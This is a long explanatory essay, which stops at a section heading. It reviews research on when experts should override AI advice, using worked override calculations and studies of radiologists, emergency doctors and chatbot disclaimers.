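# Does expertise make distrust of AI useful? Evidence on experts who must decide when an AI is wrong

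## What does it mean to distrust an AI at the right time?

Many experts now make decisions with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Radiologists read scans on which software has already marked possible tumours. Judges see computed estimates of how likely a defendant is to offend again, and child-protection workers see risk scores for the families they screen. In these jobs a person still makes the final decision, partly because the AI is sometimes wrong. The European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk (Peters and Scharlau, 2025, *Interacting with fallible AI*).

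Human oversight of an AI does little good unless the overseer can tell bad advice from good. Knowing the subject should help, and researchers in psychology, medicine and economics have tested whether it does. But an expert who rejects a lot of wrong advice may also be rejecting a lot of correct advice.

### One scan and four outcomes

A radiologist is looking at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, which an AI has classified as showing cancer. The breast is dense, meaning it contains a lot of glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on the X-ray, as tumours do. The radiologist knows that mammography works poorly on such breasts, so the classification looks doubtful. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) uses a similar case as an illustration but does not test it. The case shows how an expert's knowledge of a type of scan can give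 them a reason to look again.

The radiologist must now decide whether to call the patient back for more tests. The AI is either right or wrong, and the radiologist either follows its advice or does not.

| | The AI is right: there is a cancer | The AI is wrong: there is no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **The radiologist follows the advice** | The patient gets the tests she needs | A healthy patient goes through more tests, perhaps a biopsy |
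| **The radiologist rejects the advice** | A cancer goes untreated | A healthy patient avoids needless tests |

(An AI can also err the other way, by classifying a scan as clear when there is a cancer on it. Following the advice then means missing the cancer.)

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. An override is a final decision that goes against the AI's advice, so it can correct an error or introduce one. Some researchers call over-reliance "overtrust" or "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

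Reliance is a behaviour and does not always match the feeling of trust. Peters and colleagues point out that people sometimes follow a system they report little trust in and ignore one they report trusting. They also describe an earlier experiment by other researchers in which participants trusted correct advice more than incorrect advice. But participants' trust also rose when the researchers added heat maps, coloured overlays meant to show which parts of an image drove the AI's answer, even though these were random. It remained unclear whether participants had failed to notice the wrong advice or had noticed it and followed it anyway. This matters because an expert who misses an error needs different help from one who sees it and defers to the AI.

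Two tendencies lead people to make the errors shown in the table. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. Automation neglect is the tendency to give the AI's advice too little weight relative to one's own judgment. A single bad decision isn't proof of either, since a radiologist may have examined a shadow carefully and still made the same mistake as the software.

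An expert with blanket distrust is equally suspicious of all the AI's advice, while one with calibrated distrust is more suspicious when the AI is more likely to be wrong. Calibrated distrust depends on discernment, the ability to tell the AI's wrong advice from its right advice in each case. If two radiologists overrode the same number of the AI's findings in a year, one out of blanket distrust and the other through discernment, their patients would fare very differently, because the second radiologist would override more of the findings that were wrong.

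### Why average accuracy does not identify the bad cases

A common recommendation is to trust an AI as much as its performance deserves. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) traces this idea through research on automation, where several authors define appropriate trust as a match between how well a person thinks a system performs and how well it actually performs. This recommendation is sensible as far as it goes, because someone who thinks a poor system is excellent will follow it too often.

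But this match is with the system's overall accuracy, and the radiologist has to decide about one scan. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of every 100 scans and the radiologist knows this figure exactly. The radiologist's trust then fits the system perfectly, but the radiologist can't tell from that figure which ten scans to doubt, because it applies equally to every scan. A radiologist who overrode one finding in ten at random, to match the error rate, would on average reject nine correct findings for every wrong one.

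Knowing where an AI's errors fall would help. Some researchers therefore hope that users will form a correct picture of a model's "error boundaries", the limits beyond which it tends to fail. A radiologist might learn, for instance, that a system does well on fatty breasts and badly on dense ones, and so doubt its findings on dense breasts. But most of those findings could still be correct. To tell which ones are wrong, the radiologist needs evidence from the scan itself or contextual information, which is whatever the expert knows about a case that the AI was not given. For example, the radiologist may know that the patient had surgery on that breast two years ago, so a patch the AI flagged as suspicious may be a scar.

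In *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Peters and colleagues doubt that a person who could always tell right advice from wrong would need the AI. They compare such a person to a mathematician who uses a calculator for convenience and faces no uncertainty that would call for trust or distrust. Peters concedes that a survey he co-wrote had oversimplified the goal by describing it as relying on correct advice and never on incorrect advice. He later added something vaguer to the goal, an intuition of when to expect errors.

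The point about the calculator holds for perfect discernment but is weaker when discernment is imperfect, because judging an answer is often easier than producing it. A radiologist may overlook a small tumour in a busy session but recognise it at once when software marks the spot, and may also recognise that another mark is a harmless cyst. The radiologist needs the AI and can also correct it. This makes complementary performance possible, where a human and an AI together do better than either alone.

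### Can a person trust and distrust the same system?

Peters and Visser argue that when experts follow too much wrong advice from an AI, lowering their trust in it is the wrong remedy. People who trust an AI less are less willing to rely on anything it produces, so over-reliance falls but under-reliance rises. The aim should be to prevent reliance only in the cases where relying would be a mistake.

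Peters and Visser trace the problem to the definition of trust that AI research took, by way of research on automation, from the organisational psychologists Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. It defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. This willingness doesn't involve checking, and reducing it doesn't make people check. To catch an error, a person must look for reasons not to rely on the AI. Peters and Visser connect this search with distrust, which is typically marked by vigilance, skepticism and wariness. They therefore want users to have a healthy amount of distrust as well as enough trust to use the system.

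They support the proposal with psychological experiments in which distrust had good effects. Suspicious participants were more creative in some studies and remembered more in others. They were also less likely to attribute other people's behaviour to character when circumstances would explain it. In one of the memory studies, participants in a trusting state accepted more misinformation. A plausible explanation is that suspicious people think of alternatives to what they are presented with, as a radiologist does when asking what else a white patch could be.

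This evidence is rather indirect, because the experiments were about suspicion in general and not about experts judging an AI. They also do not show that people become suspicious of the right things. The psychologist Ruth Mayo, whose work Peters and colleagues draw on, calls distrust a "double-edged sword" because suspicious people also neglect correct information. Distrust can therefore reduce over-reliance but cause under-reliance.

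The proposal also assumes that a person can trust and distrust someone at the same time, an idea from *Trust and Distrust* (Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, 1998). The paper treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes, whereas the older view placed them at opposite ends of one scale, so that losing trust meant gaining distrust. In the paper's framework, a person with low trust lacks hope and confidence in the other party, while a person with high distrust expects harm and watches for it. When trust and distrust are both high, people pursue the opportunities in a relationship while monitoring its risks.

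Many radiologists would probably recognise this last attitude. A radiologist might use an AI every day because it finds small tumours that people miss when they are tired, and still recheck everything it marks on a dense breast. On a questionnaire with a single scale from distrust to trust, this radiologist would score somewhere in the middle, and so would a colleague who had never used the software and had no opinion of it.

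A single scale from trust to distrust could describe a radiologist who trusts the AI on fatty breasts and distrusts it on dense ones, if the scale were applied to each kind of scan separately. This account is somewhat persuasive for decisions about individual cases, but it fits less well when someone follows a piece of advice and checks it at the same time.

### The evidence from questionnaires

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested statistically whether trust and distrust need separate scales. They used the most common questionnaire in the field, which dates from 2000 and has twelve statements, seven expressing trust ("I am confident in the AI") and five expressing distrust. Its developers had found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, and had concluded that one scale was enough.

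For the new study, researchers recruited 1,485 U.S. residents online. Each participant watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and badly in the other. When it performed badly, the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing, or the chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants rated the twelve statements after each video. The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well an assumed number of underlying attitudes accounts for the pattern in people's answers.

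A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fit the answers better than a model with one factor. On an index of fit where 0.95 or more counts as good, the two-factor model scored 0.952 and the one-factor model 0.887. On an index of error that should stay below 0.06, the two-factor model scored 0.103, which was still too high but lower than the one-factor model's 0.157. Positive feelings were also moderately linked to trust but only weakly, and negatively, to distrust.

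Scharowski and colleagues raise a reason for caution themselves. Every trust statement is worded positively and every distrust statement negatively. People tend to answer negatively worded items somewhat differently, whatever the topic, and this habit alone can make one attitude look like two. It has done so in questionnaires about usability and about the look of websites. The researchers reply that no theory predicted two attitudes in those areas, whereas one does here. That is a fair reason to keep measuring both trust and distrust, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the wording produced the split, because the data were supposed to support that theory.

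The average scores do not settle whether trust and distrust are one attitude or two either. For the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 4.57 after the good video and 2.00 after the bad one, while distrust averaged 2.31 and 4.81. The scores would look much the same if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale. The videos showed an AI doing well or badly, so they gave viewers little reason to feel strong trust and strong distrust together, which is the case that would separate the two theories most clearly. Peters, who favours the two-attitude view, acknowledges that the question is still open.

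Whether distrust is a separate attitude or the low end of trust, we can still ask if the advice an expert doubts is actually wrong.

### Doubting the answer and doubting the purpose

Some distrust of AI has little to do with errors. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that scores a person's risk of future illnesses, which a health insurer uses to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer may well distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate the risks. They call this attitude healthy distrust, which they define as a justified, careful or negative stance toward the way somebody uses an AI in a particular social setting. More accurate scores would not remove this distrust, because it concerns whose interests the system serves.

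The radiologist with the dense mammogram has a narrower worry, which is whether this finding is true. The kind of distrust relevant to catching errors is doubt about whether a piece of advice is accurate, and a person can doubt advice from a system whose makers and owners mean well.

One argument in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* does apply to accuracy, namely that distrust of one thing has to rest on trust in something else. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis trusts their own experience with that diagnosis, and the AI's answer looks out of place compared with it. A person with nothing else to trust has no basis for doubting the advice. Paaßen and colleagues observe that this basis need not be medical knowledge, since a computer scientist who knows no medicine might distrust a medical AI's result after spotting artefacts in the image.

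Distrust can therefore only be as good as the judgment it rests on. Self-calibration is how well a person's confidence in their own answers matches how often they are right. It matters here because an expert who is confident but mistaken will override good advice.

### Two claims about expertise

After an experiment in which telling people without special training to be skeptical of an AI did not improve their decisions, Peters and Scharlau suggested that expertise may make distrust beneficial, or may be what allows a person to distrust at the right time in the first place. These are different claims and need different evidence.

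Suppose an expert and a novice are equally suspicious of an AI's finding. When they look again, the novice has little knowledge to draw on, while the expert compares the shape and edges of the white patch with thousands of others and gets the right answer more often. Expertise would then make distrust useful by improving what a person does once suspicious. The suspicion itself could come from anywhere, including a warning label or a supervisor, and could apply equally to all the AI's advice. To test this claim, researchers would make experts and novices equally suspicious and compare their decisions.

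Now suppose nobody has prompted the novice or the expert. The novice accepts the AI's finding on the dense breast as readily as any other, while the expert hesitates over it and moves quickly through the next ten. In this case, expertise affects when a person distrusts the AI. To test this, researchers would not try to change how much people trust the AI, and would check whether experts' doubts fall on wrong advice more often than novices' doubts do.

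Either claim could be true without the other. An expert may be excellent at checking an AI's answers but never feel the need to, in which case a well-timed warning would help a lot. Or an expert may feel uneasy at the right moments but then persuade themselves that the AI is right.

Both claims could also be false. Peters and Visser cite automation research in which operators stopped using a system when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Experts have good reason to trust themselves. If training mostly adds self-confidence, experts will override the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, and researchers who look only at the AI's errors will mistake that for discernment.

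## When does overriding an AI improve decisions?

Overriding an AI improves decisions only if the expert corrects more errors than they introduce. That depends on how well the expert can tell when the AI is wrong and on how often the AI is right.

In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows cancer, overriding the AI always corrects a wrong answer and always turns a right answer into an error. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, h the share of its errors that the expert overrides, and f the share of its right answers that the expert overrides.

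The AI is wrong on a share 1 − p of all cases, and the expert corrects a share h of those. The AI is right on a share p, and the expert overrides a share f of those. Compared with following the AI every time, overriding improves decisions only if

(1 − p)h > pf

which is the same as

h/f > p/(1 − p)

The left side is how many times more likely the expert is to override a wrong answer than a correct one, and the right side is how many correct answers the AI gives for every wrong one. This means that more than half of the expert's overrides must be correct for overriding to improve decisions.

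Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and a radiologist overrides 60% of its errors (h) and 5% of its right answers (f). The radiologist corrects 60 errors and causes 45 new ones, for a net gain of 15 right answers. The overrides improve accuracy because h/f is 12, which is above 9, the ratio of the AI's right answers to its errors.

Now suppose the hospital buys a better AI, which is right on 98% of scans, and the radiologist still overrides 60% of its errors and 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 scans, the AI makes 20 errors. The radiologist corrects 12 of them but introduces 49 new ones, a net increase of 37 errors. The ratio of the radiologist's two override rates is still 12, but it now needs to exceed 49 for overriding to improve accuracy. This radiologist's overrides do more harm than good once the AI is right on more than about 92% of scans.

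This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless recall, a radiologist who overrides an AI's "clear" needs a ratio only a tenth as high, and it can make sense to recall a patient whose scan is probably fine. The relevant p here is the AI's accuracy on the scans it calls clear, which is usually very high because most patients have no cancer. Overriding is harder to justify when there are more than two possible answers, since an expert can reject one wrong answer and choose another.

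### Blanket distrust and the threshold for overriding

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines tell a signal from background noise, helps to separate an expert's readiness to distrust an AI from their ability to tell when it is wrong. Here the signal is an error by the AI. Each piece of advice raises some doubt, and the expert overrides the AI when that doubt passes a threshold. Wrong advice tends to raise more doubt than right advice, but the levels of doubt overlap, so any threshold will lead the expert to accept some wrong advice and override some right advice.

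Discernment is how much more an expert doubts wrong advice than right advice, on average. This difference, measured in standard deviations (a unit of spread), is called d-prime. An expert with a d-prime of zero doubts right and wrong advice equally. In the simplest version of the theory, where both kinds of doubt follow bell curves of the same width, the radiologist above has a d-prime of about 1.9.

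The radiologist can change the threshold without becoming any better at telling right advice from wrong. The table shows what happens over 1,000 scans when the AI is right on 90% of them and d-prime stays at 1.9.

| Threshold for overriding | AI errors overridden (h) | Right answers overridden (f) | Errors corrected | Errors caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42% | 1.8% | 42 | 16 | +26 |
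| Medium | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| Low | 85% | 20% | 85 | 180 | −95 |

The low threshold represents blanket distrust. A radiologist might adopt it after a supervisor warns that the software makes mistakes, and would then need less doubt to override any of its findings. Compared with the medium threshold, the radiologist catches 25 more errors (85 instead of 60) but causes 135 more by overriding correct findings. If a study reported only the caught errors, the warning would appear to have worked.

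The same low threshold can improve decisions on scans that the AI often misreads. Suppose the AI is right on only 70% of scans of dense breasts. Over 1,000 of these scans, the suspicious radiologist would correct 255 errors and cause 140, for a net gain of 115 correct readings. So calibrated distrust can help even when the radiologist knows only which kind of scan the AI tends to get wrong.

### The broken leg

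Psychologists were arguing about when to overrule a formula long before modern AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians' judgment with simple statistical methods, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one.

Meehl nevertheless described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn from his doctor that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick with the equation, which doesn't account for broken legs because they were too rare to matter in the data used to build it.

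Experts who override an AI often believe they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) accepted that such cases exist, but argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many of them, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. The paper also suggested that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, though it said that researchers had yet to study this properly.

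The suggestion makes sense given how high the threshold for overriding must be. If an AI is right on 98% of scans, a radiologist with a d-prime of 1.9 can still improve on it a little, but only by overriding it on about 4 scans in 1,000, which corrects roughly 3 errors and causes 1. The radiologist will feel at least some doubt about far more scans than that, so overriding so few takes a lot of restraint.

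The broken leg is such a good reason to override an AI because it is easy to verify and almost settles the question by itself. A radiologist who learns that the AI has flagged a surgical scar has a similar reason, but one who merely thinks that a patch looks a bit too smooth for a tumour does not, and may be wrong about as often as the AI.

### Where discernment comes from

An expert's doubts can match an AI's errors only if the expert has something the AI lacks. The expert may have extra information, such as a medicine that a patient mentions, or may interpret the same data differently and so make different mistakes.

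An expert who reads the same image as an AI and makes the same mistakes adds very little. If both a radiologist and an AI mistake a certain kind of cyst for a tumour, the radiologist will not doubt the AI when it makes that error. Worse, their agreement may reassure everyone involved.

An expert can make different mistakes from an AI and still gain nothing by overriding it. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right on 90% of 1,000 scans and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 180 scans, and each will be right on 90 of those. A radiologist who always overrides the AI corrects 90 of its errors but adds 90 new ones, so accuracy stays at 90%. To do better, the radiologist has to recognize which of the 180 scans they are likely to be right about. Good self-calibration, for example, would make them more confident when they are right.

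Overriding an AI also improves decisions only if the AI's errors follow some pattern. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If all of an AI's errors were random in this sense, the best policy would be to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate on average.

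### Testing whether experts know something the algorithm does not

An expert can have useful information that the algorithm lacks and still make worse predictions overall, for example by using the rest of the information badly. Comparing experts' accuracy with the algorithm's therefore can't establish whether the experts have anything to add.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that avoids the problem. They used records of 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract, and whom doctors had to decide whether to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates a patient's risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease.

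The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts, so neither the score nor any other algorithm using those facts could distinguish them. They then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, swapping should have made the decisions better about as often as it made them worse.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on the score's nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2. It made no difference in the others, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A result this good would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, so the doctors clearly knew something that the score did not include. They may have known whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among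 the nine facts.

Yet the doctors' decisions were right for only 55% of patients. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% of all patients needed admission. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. That comparison is a bit unfair to the doctors, who were trying not to send anyone home in danger. They missed only about 1% of the patients who needed admission, while the rule would have missed 27%. But a more cautious rule, admitting everyone with a score above 1, would have missed only about 2% and been right for 60%.

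A doctor's decision can affect the outcome later used to judge it. The researchers counted an urgent procedure in hospital as a sign that the patient had needed admission, but being admitted makes a patient more likely to get such a procedure. This problem is probably modest, because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure at these hospitals, and the records showed whether discharged patients came back.

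Even when experts have extra information, using it may not improve the average prediction much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a follow-up with the same patients, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted them into seven groups within which a family of simple algorithms could make no further useful distinctions. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions for all 724 patients in a test sample reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers argue for using doctors' judgment only in the groups where it helps.

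### Radiologists and the scans on which every algorithm agrees

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied similar methods to 500 chest X-rays. Eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists had checked the images for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. On average, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. The radiologists had only the X-rays to go on, so anything they added had to come from reading the images differently.

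All eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), and many of these reports were wrong. The three radiologists cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group who had no collapse. All three radiologists' answers in this group correlated better with the true diagnoses than the algorithms' answers, which scored zero because they were the same for every patient. The researchers conclude that human judgment is especially valuable where algorithms make similar mistakes.

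But the radiologists also wrongly cleared 16%, 27% and 7% of the patients who did have a collapsed lung, so the override condition is worth applying. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. If each radiologist's reading had replaced the algorithms' answer on these X-rays, the first radiologist would have corrected 18 errors and caused 17, a net gain of one right answer. The second would have corrected 20 and caused 29, a net loss of nine, and the third would have corrected 8 and caused 7, a net gain of one.

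The radiologists saw things that eight algorithms missed, but overriding the algorithms on every disagreement would still have achieved little. To do better, they would have needed to override only when they had strong reasons, or to have information beyond the image. Even these figures may overstate the radiologists' accuracy, because the study defined the correct diagnosis as the majority vote of five other radiologists. Any mistake that radiologists tend to share would have counted as correct.

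### How studies separate over-reliance from under-reliance

Applying the override condition to an experiment requires separate results for when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which a single score can hide. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised "appropriate reliance", or how often people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. When an AI is right more often than not, people can raise this kind of score just by following it more.

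Even separate figures for right and wrong advice leave something out. A radiologist who ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI may have changed a correct reading because of it, or may have made the same mistake independently. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer alone, then see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. They consider only the cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's, and calculate two rates:

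- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, people kept their own answer 72% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance), and 70% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right (a relative AI reliance of 30%). Such similar rates are close to blanket distrust, though the researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, these rates were 69% and 61%. This is slightly better, but people with the AI's help still did not do significantly better than they had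 done alone.

The AI in this experiment was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the reviews people saw so that it would be wrong on half of them. Many experiments need extra errors like this because there would otherwise be too few to study. These errors also make overriding look better than it would be in practice. For overriding to improve decisions, h/f only has to exceed 1 when the AI is right half the time, but it has to exceed about 6 when the AI is right 86% of the time.

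Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. People don't know whether the advice is right when they decide, so a sensible decision can turn out badly. The definition can also give contradictory diagnoses. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, it seems they should have followed it more. But researchers often find that most of those people's errors came from accepting bad advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

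They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person's own answer and the AI's are to be right in each case, and chooses between them. They also calculate how well this ideal decision-maker would do if they had to accept the AI's answer as often as the real people did. Any resulting drop in performance is "reliance loss", the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining gap between the ideal decision-maker and the real people is "discrimination loss", the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases. Roughly, reliance loss comes from a badly placed threshold and discrimination loss from poor discernment.

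Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either alone. They followed it somewhat more than the ideal decision-maker would have, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. But nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, and the reliance loss was tiny. Making these people more suspicious of the AI in general would hardly have helped, because they were already following it about as often as they should, but on the wrong questions.

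The method can also show when there is little to gain from knowing when to override the AI. In another experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing by considering the participants' answers.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten looked only at whether people's final answers followed right or wrong advice, while ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. If a person and an AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the first method counts this as over-reliance and the second excludes it. A more serious limitation for questions about expertise is that 20 of the 22 experiments tested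 lay people or crowd workers, who had little specialist knowledge that could give them reason to doubt the AI.

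## Does telling people to be skeptical help?

In experiments, telling people to be skeptical of an AI has usually changed their decisions very little. Two experiments with chatbots found signs of a benefit, but tests on radiologists and medical students did not. The most detailed evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task.

A warning is an easy way to make people suspicious, and chatbot companies already print one under their products' answers. Because it applies equally to all of an AI's advice, it risks making people distrust right and wrong advice alike. But it could still help them tell the two apart if it made them look again, because a second look may reveal signs of error in wrong advice and reassure them about right advice.

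### An AI that gets worse and then recovers

Peters and Scharlau tested this on 131 people, 61 of them students in a laboratory in Germany and the other 70 online. They ran two tasks in each setting, making four experiments. In one task, people worked out rules about colour, proportions and curved edges from examples, and used them to sort coloured shapes into two types. In the other, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

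Everyone first sorted 216 images alone. In a second session, at least a day later, they did the task again with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the advice so they could control when it was wrong. It was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Over the next 72, its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and for the last 72 it went back to 90%.

Before the second session, one group read a neutral instruction that described the AI as very good at the task, mentioned that it still made some errors, and encouraged people to use its advice. The other group read the same information and was also told that some of the AI's errors can be obvious to humans, and that human intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones. This group was told to use the advice but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The three best performers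 won a bonus, so people had a small financial reason not to follow bad advice.

### Results for right and wrong advice

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d-prime, which here describes how well people told the two kinds of image apart, not how well they told right advice from wrong. The average was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it, a large improvement. The skeptical group gained slightly less from the advice than the neutral group did, with average gains of 0.85 and 0.89.

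| | Skeptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in d-prime when the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Change in d-prime when the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |

The instruction to be skeptical reduced how much people gained from correct advice, and the 95% interval for the difference between the groups excluded zero. It gave them no detectable protection against wrong advice. Both groups did worse with wrong advice than they had done alone, and although the skeptical group's loss was a little smaller, the interval for that difference included zero.

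The acceptance rates show the same thing. The advice was right on about 80% of all images, so overriding it would improve accuracy only if people were more than about four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The skeptical group was 3.75 times as likely and the neutral group 3.8 times, so both would have done slightly better by following the AI every time. Over 1,000 images, the skeptical group would correct about four more of the AI's errors than the neutral group but introduce about six more of its own.

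These rates imply that discernment was about 1.2 standard deviations in both groups. The instruction lowered the threshold for overriding very slightly and did not change discernment.

When Peters and Scharlau compared acceptance rates directly, the data favoured no difference between the groups by more than ten to one, for both right and wrong advice, so it would be too strong to call the instruction harmful. Results also varied across the four experiments. The skeptical instruction seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory, but the online version of the same task showed the opposite tendency, and the researchers could not explain why.

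### People lost trust in the AI but kept using it

Participants also rated how much they trusted and distrusted the AI at five points in the second session. The first fall in accuracy, from 90% to 75%, made no clear difference to these ratings. After the falls to 60% and 45%, trust dropped and distrust rose, and neither returned to its earlier level when the AI recovered. (The abstract of the paper gives the opposite direction, but its results and discussion sections both describe a loss of trust.)

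People's use of the advice did recover. Their average d-prime was 2.0 before the run of errors, about 1.3 or 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. They evidently went back to using the AI, although they now said they trusted it less. The researchers had expected so many errors to teach people to recognise bad advice, and so to do better at the end than at the beginning, but neither group showed any sign of this.

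People who reported more distrust lost less when the advice was wrong (a correlation of 0.32) but also gained less when it was right (−0.26), which is roughly what blanket distrust would produce.

### Did the instruction make anyone suspicious?

The experiment's skeptical instruction may not have produced much skepticism. Over the whole session, the two groups' ratings of trust and distrust did not reliably differ. Both groups had read that the AI sometimes made errors and that they should use it. The results are therefore better evidence about a mild instruction than about distrust itself, and a stronger warning might have a larger effect, good or bad.

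Peters and Scharlau point out other limits. They measured trust and distrust with one question each, the stakes were far lower than in medicine or law, and they never checked whether participants could recognise bad advice.

That last limit matters most for the question of expertise. An average d-prime of 0.95 corresponds to getting roughly 68% of images right, compared with 50% by guessing. When someone at that level disagrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the person is usually wrong, and being told to think carefully doesn't change this. Telling people to use their intuition also helps little if they learned the rules for sorting shapes only a few days ago.

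This is why the researchers suggest that expertise may be what is missing and recommend similar experiments with experts. Studies of mushroom and bird identification offer a model for such experiments.

### Warnings on chatbots

The skeptical instruction resembles the disclaimers that chatbot companies show their users. Peters and Scharlau argue that these may not work either, though they note that the evidence is mixed. In a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues, showing people a disclaimer about a chatbot's limitations before they used it did not change their attitudes to its answers. But in another experiment that year, disclaimers reduced over-reliance. Peters and Scharlau suggest that repetition may explain the difference, because the warning in the second experiment appeared throughout the conversation.

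In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot tutor to students in a Canadian university database course. The students answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answers with the tutor's help. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check what it had said.

The tutor was bad at this question, and the students' scores fell after they used it. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by an average of 0.05 with the reminder and 0.14 without it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the reminder had no effect. Students who saw the reminder also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words rather than 22, perhaps because they were questioning the tutor more closely.

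However, a tutor that is mostly wrong gives people little chance to reject good advice. Anything that made students ignore the tutor, including blanket distrust, would have protected their scores. The experiment shows that a repeated warning may reduce over-reliance, but it can't show whether the students became better at telling wrong advice from right.

A second experiment did give people both right and wrong advice, in equal amounts. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people online to answer logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered, saw a chatbot's advice, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

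On the logic questions, this disclaimer seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, those who saw the disclaimer rejected wrong advice 56% of the time, against 44% for those who did not. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, 71% against 66%, although that difference could easily be chance. They were 1.62 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times without the disclaimer. The disclaimer group was also the only one whose confidence rose less after following wrong advice than after following right advice.

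This is the best evidence that a general warning can help, but it is fairly weak. Each person answered only two logic questions. The researchers tested three ways of presenting advice and calculated this ratio in four ways, once for the logic questions and three times for the jars. Of the twelve comparisons with ordinary advice, only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and one significant result among twelve can easily be luck. On the jars, the disclaimer improved the ratio each time, but none of these improvements was statistically significant.

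The improvement would also be too small for many real uses. People who saw the disclaimer were about twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. That ratio is high enough to make overriding the AI worthwhile when half of its advice is wrong, as in this study, but far too low when an AI is right nine times in ten.

### Does repeating the warning explain the difference?

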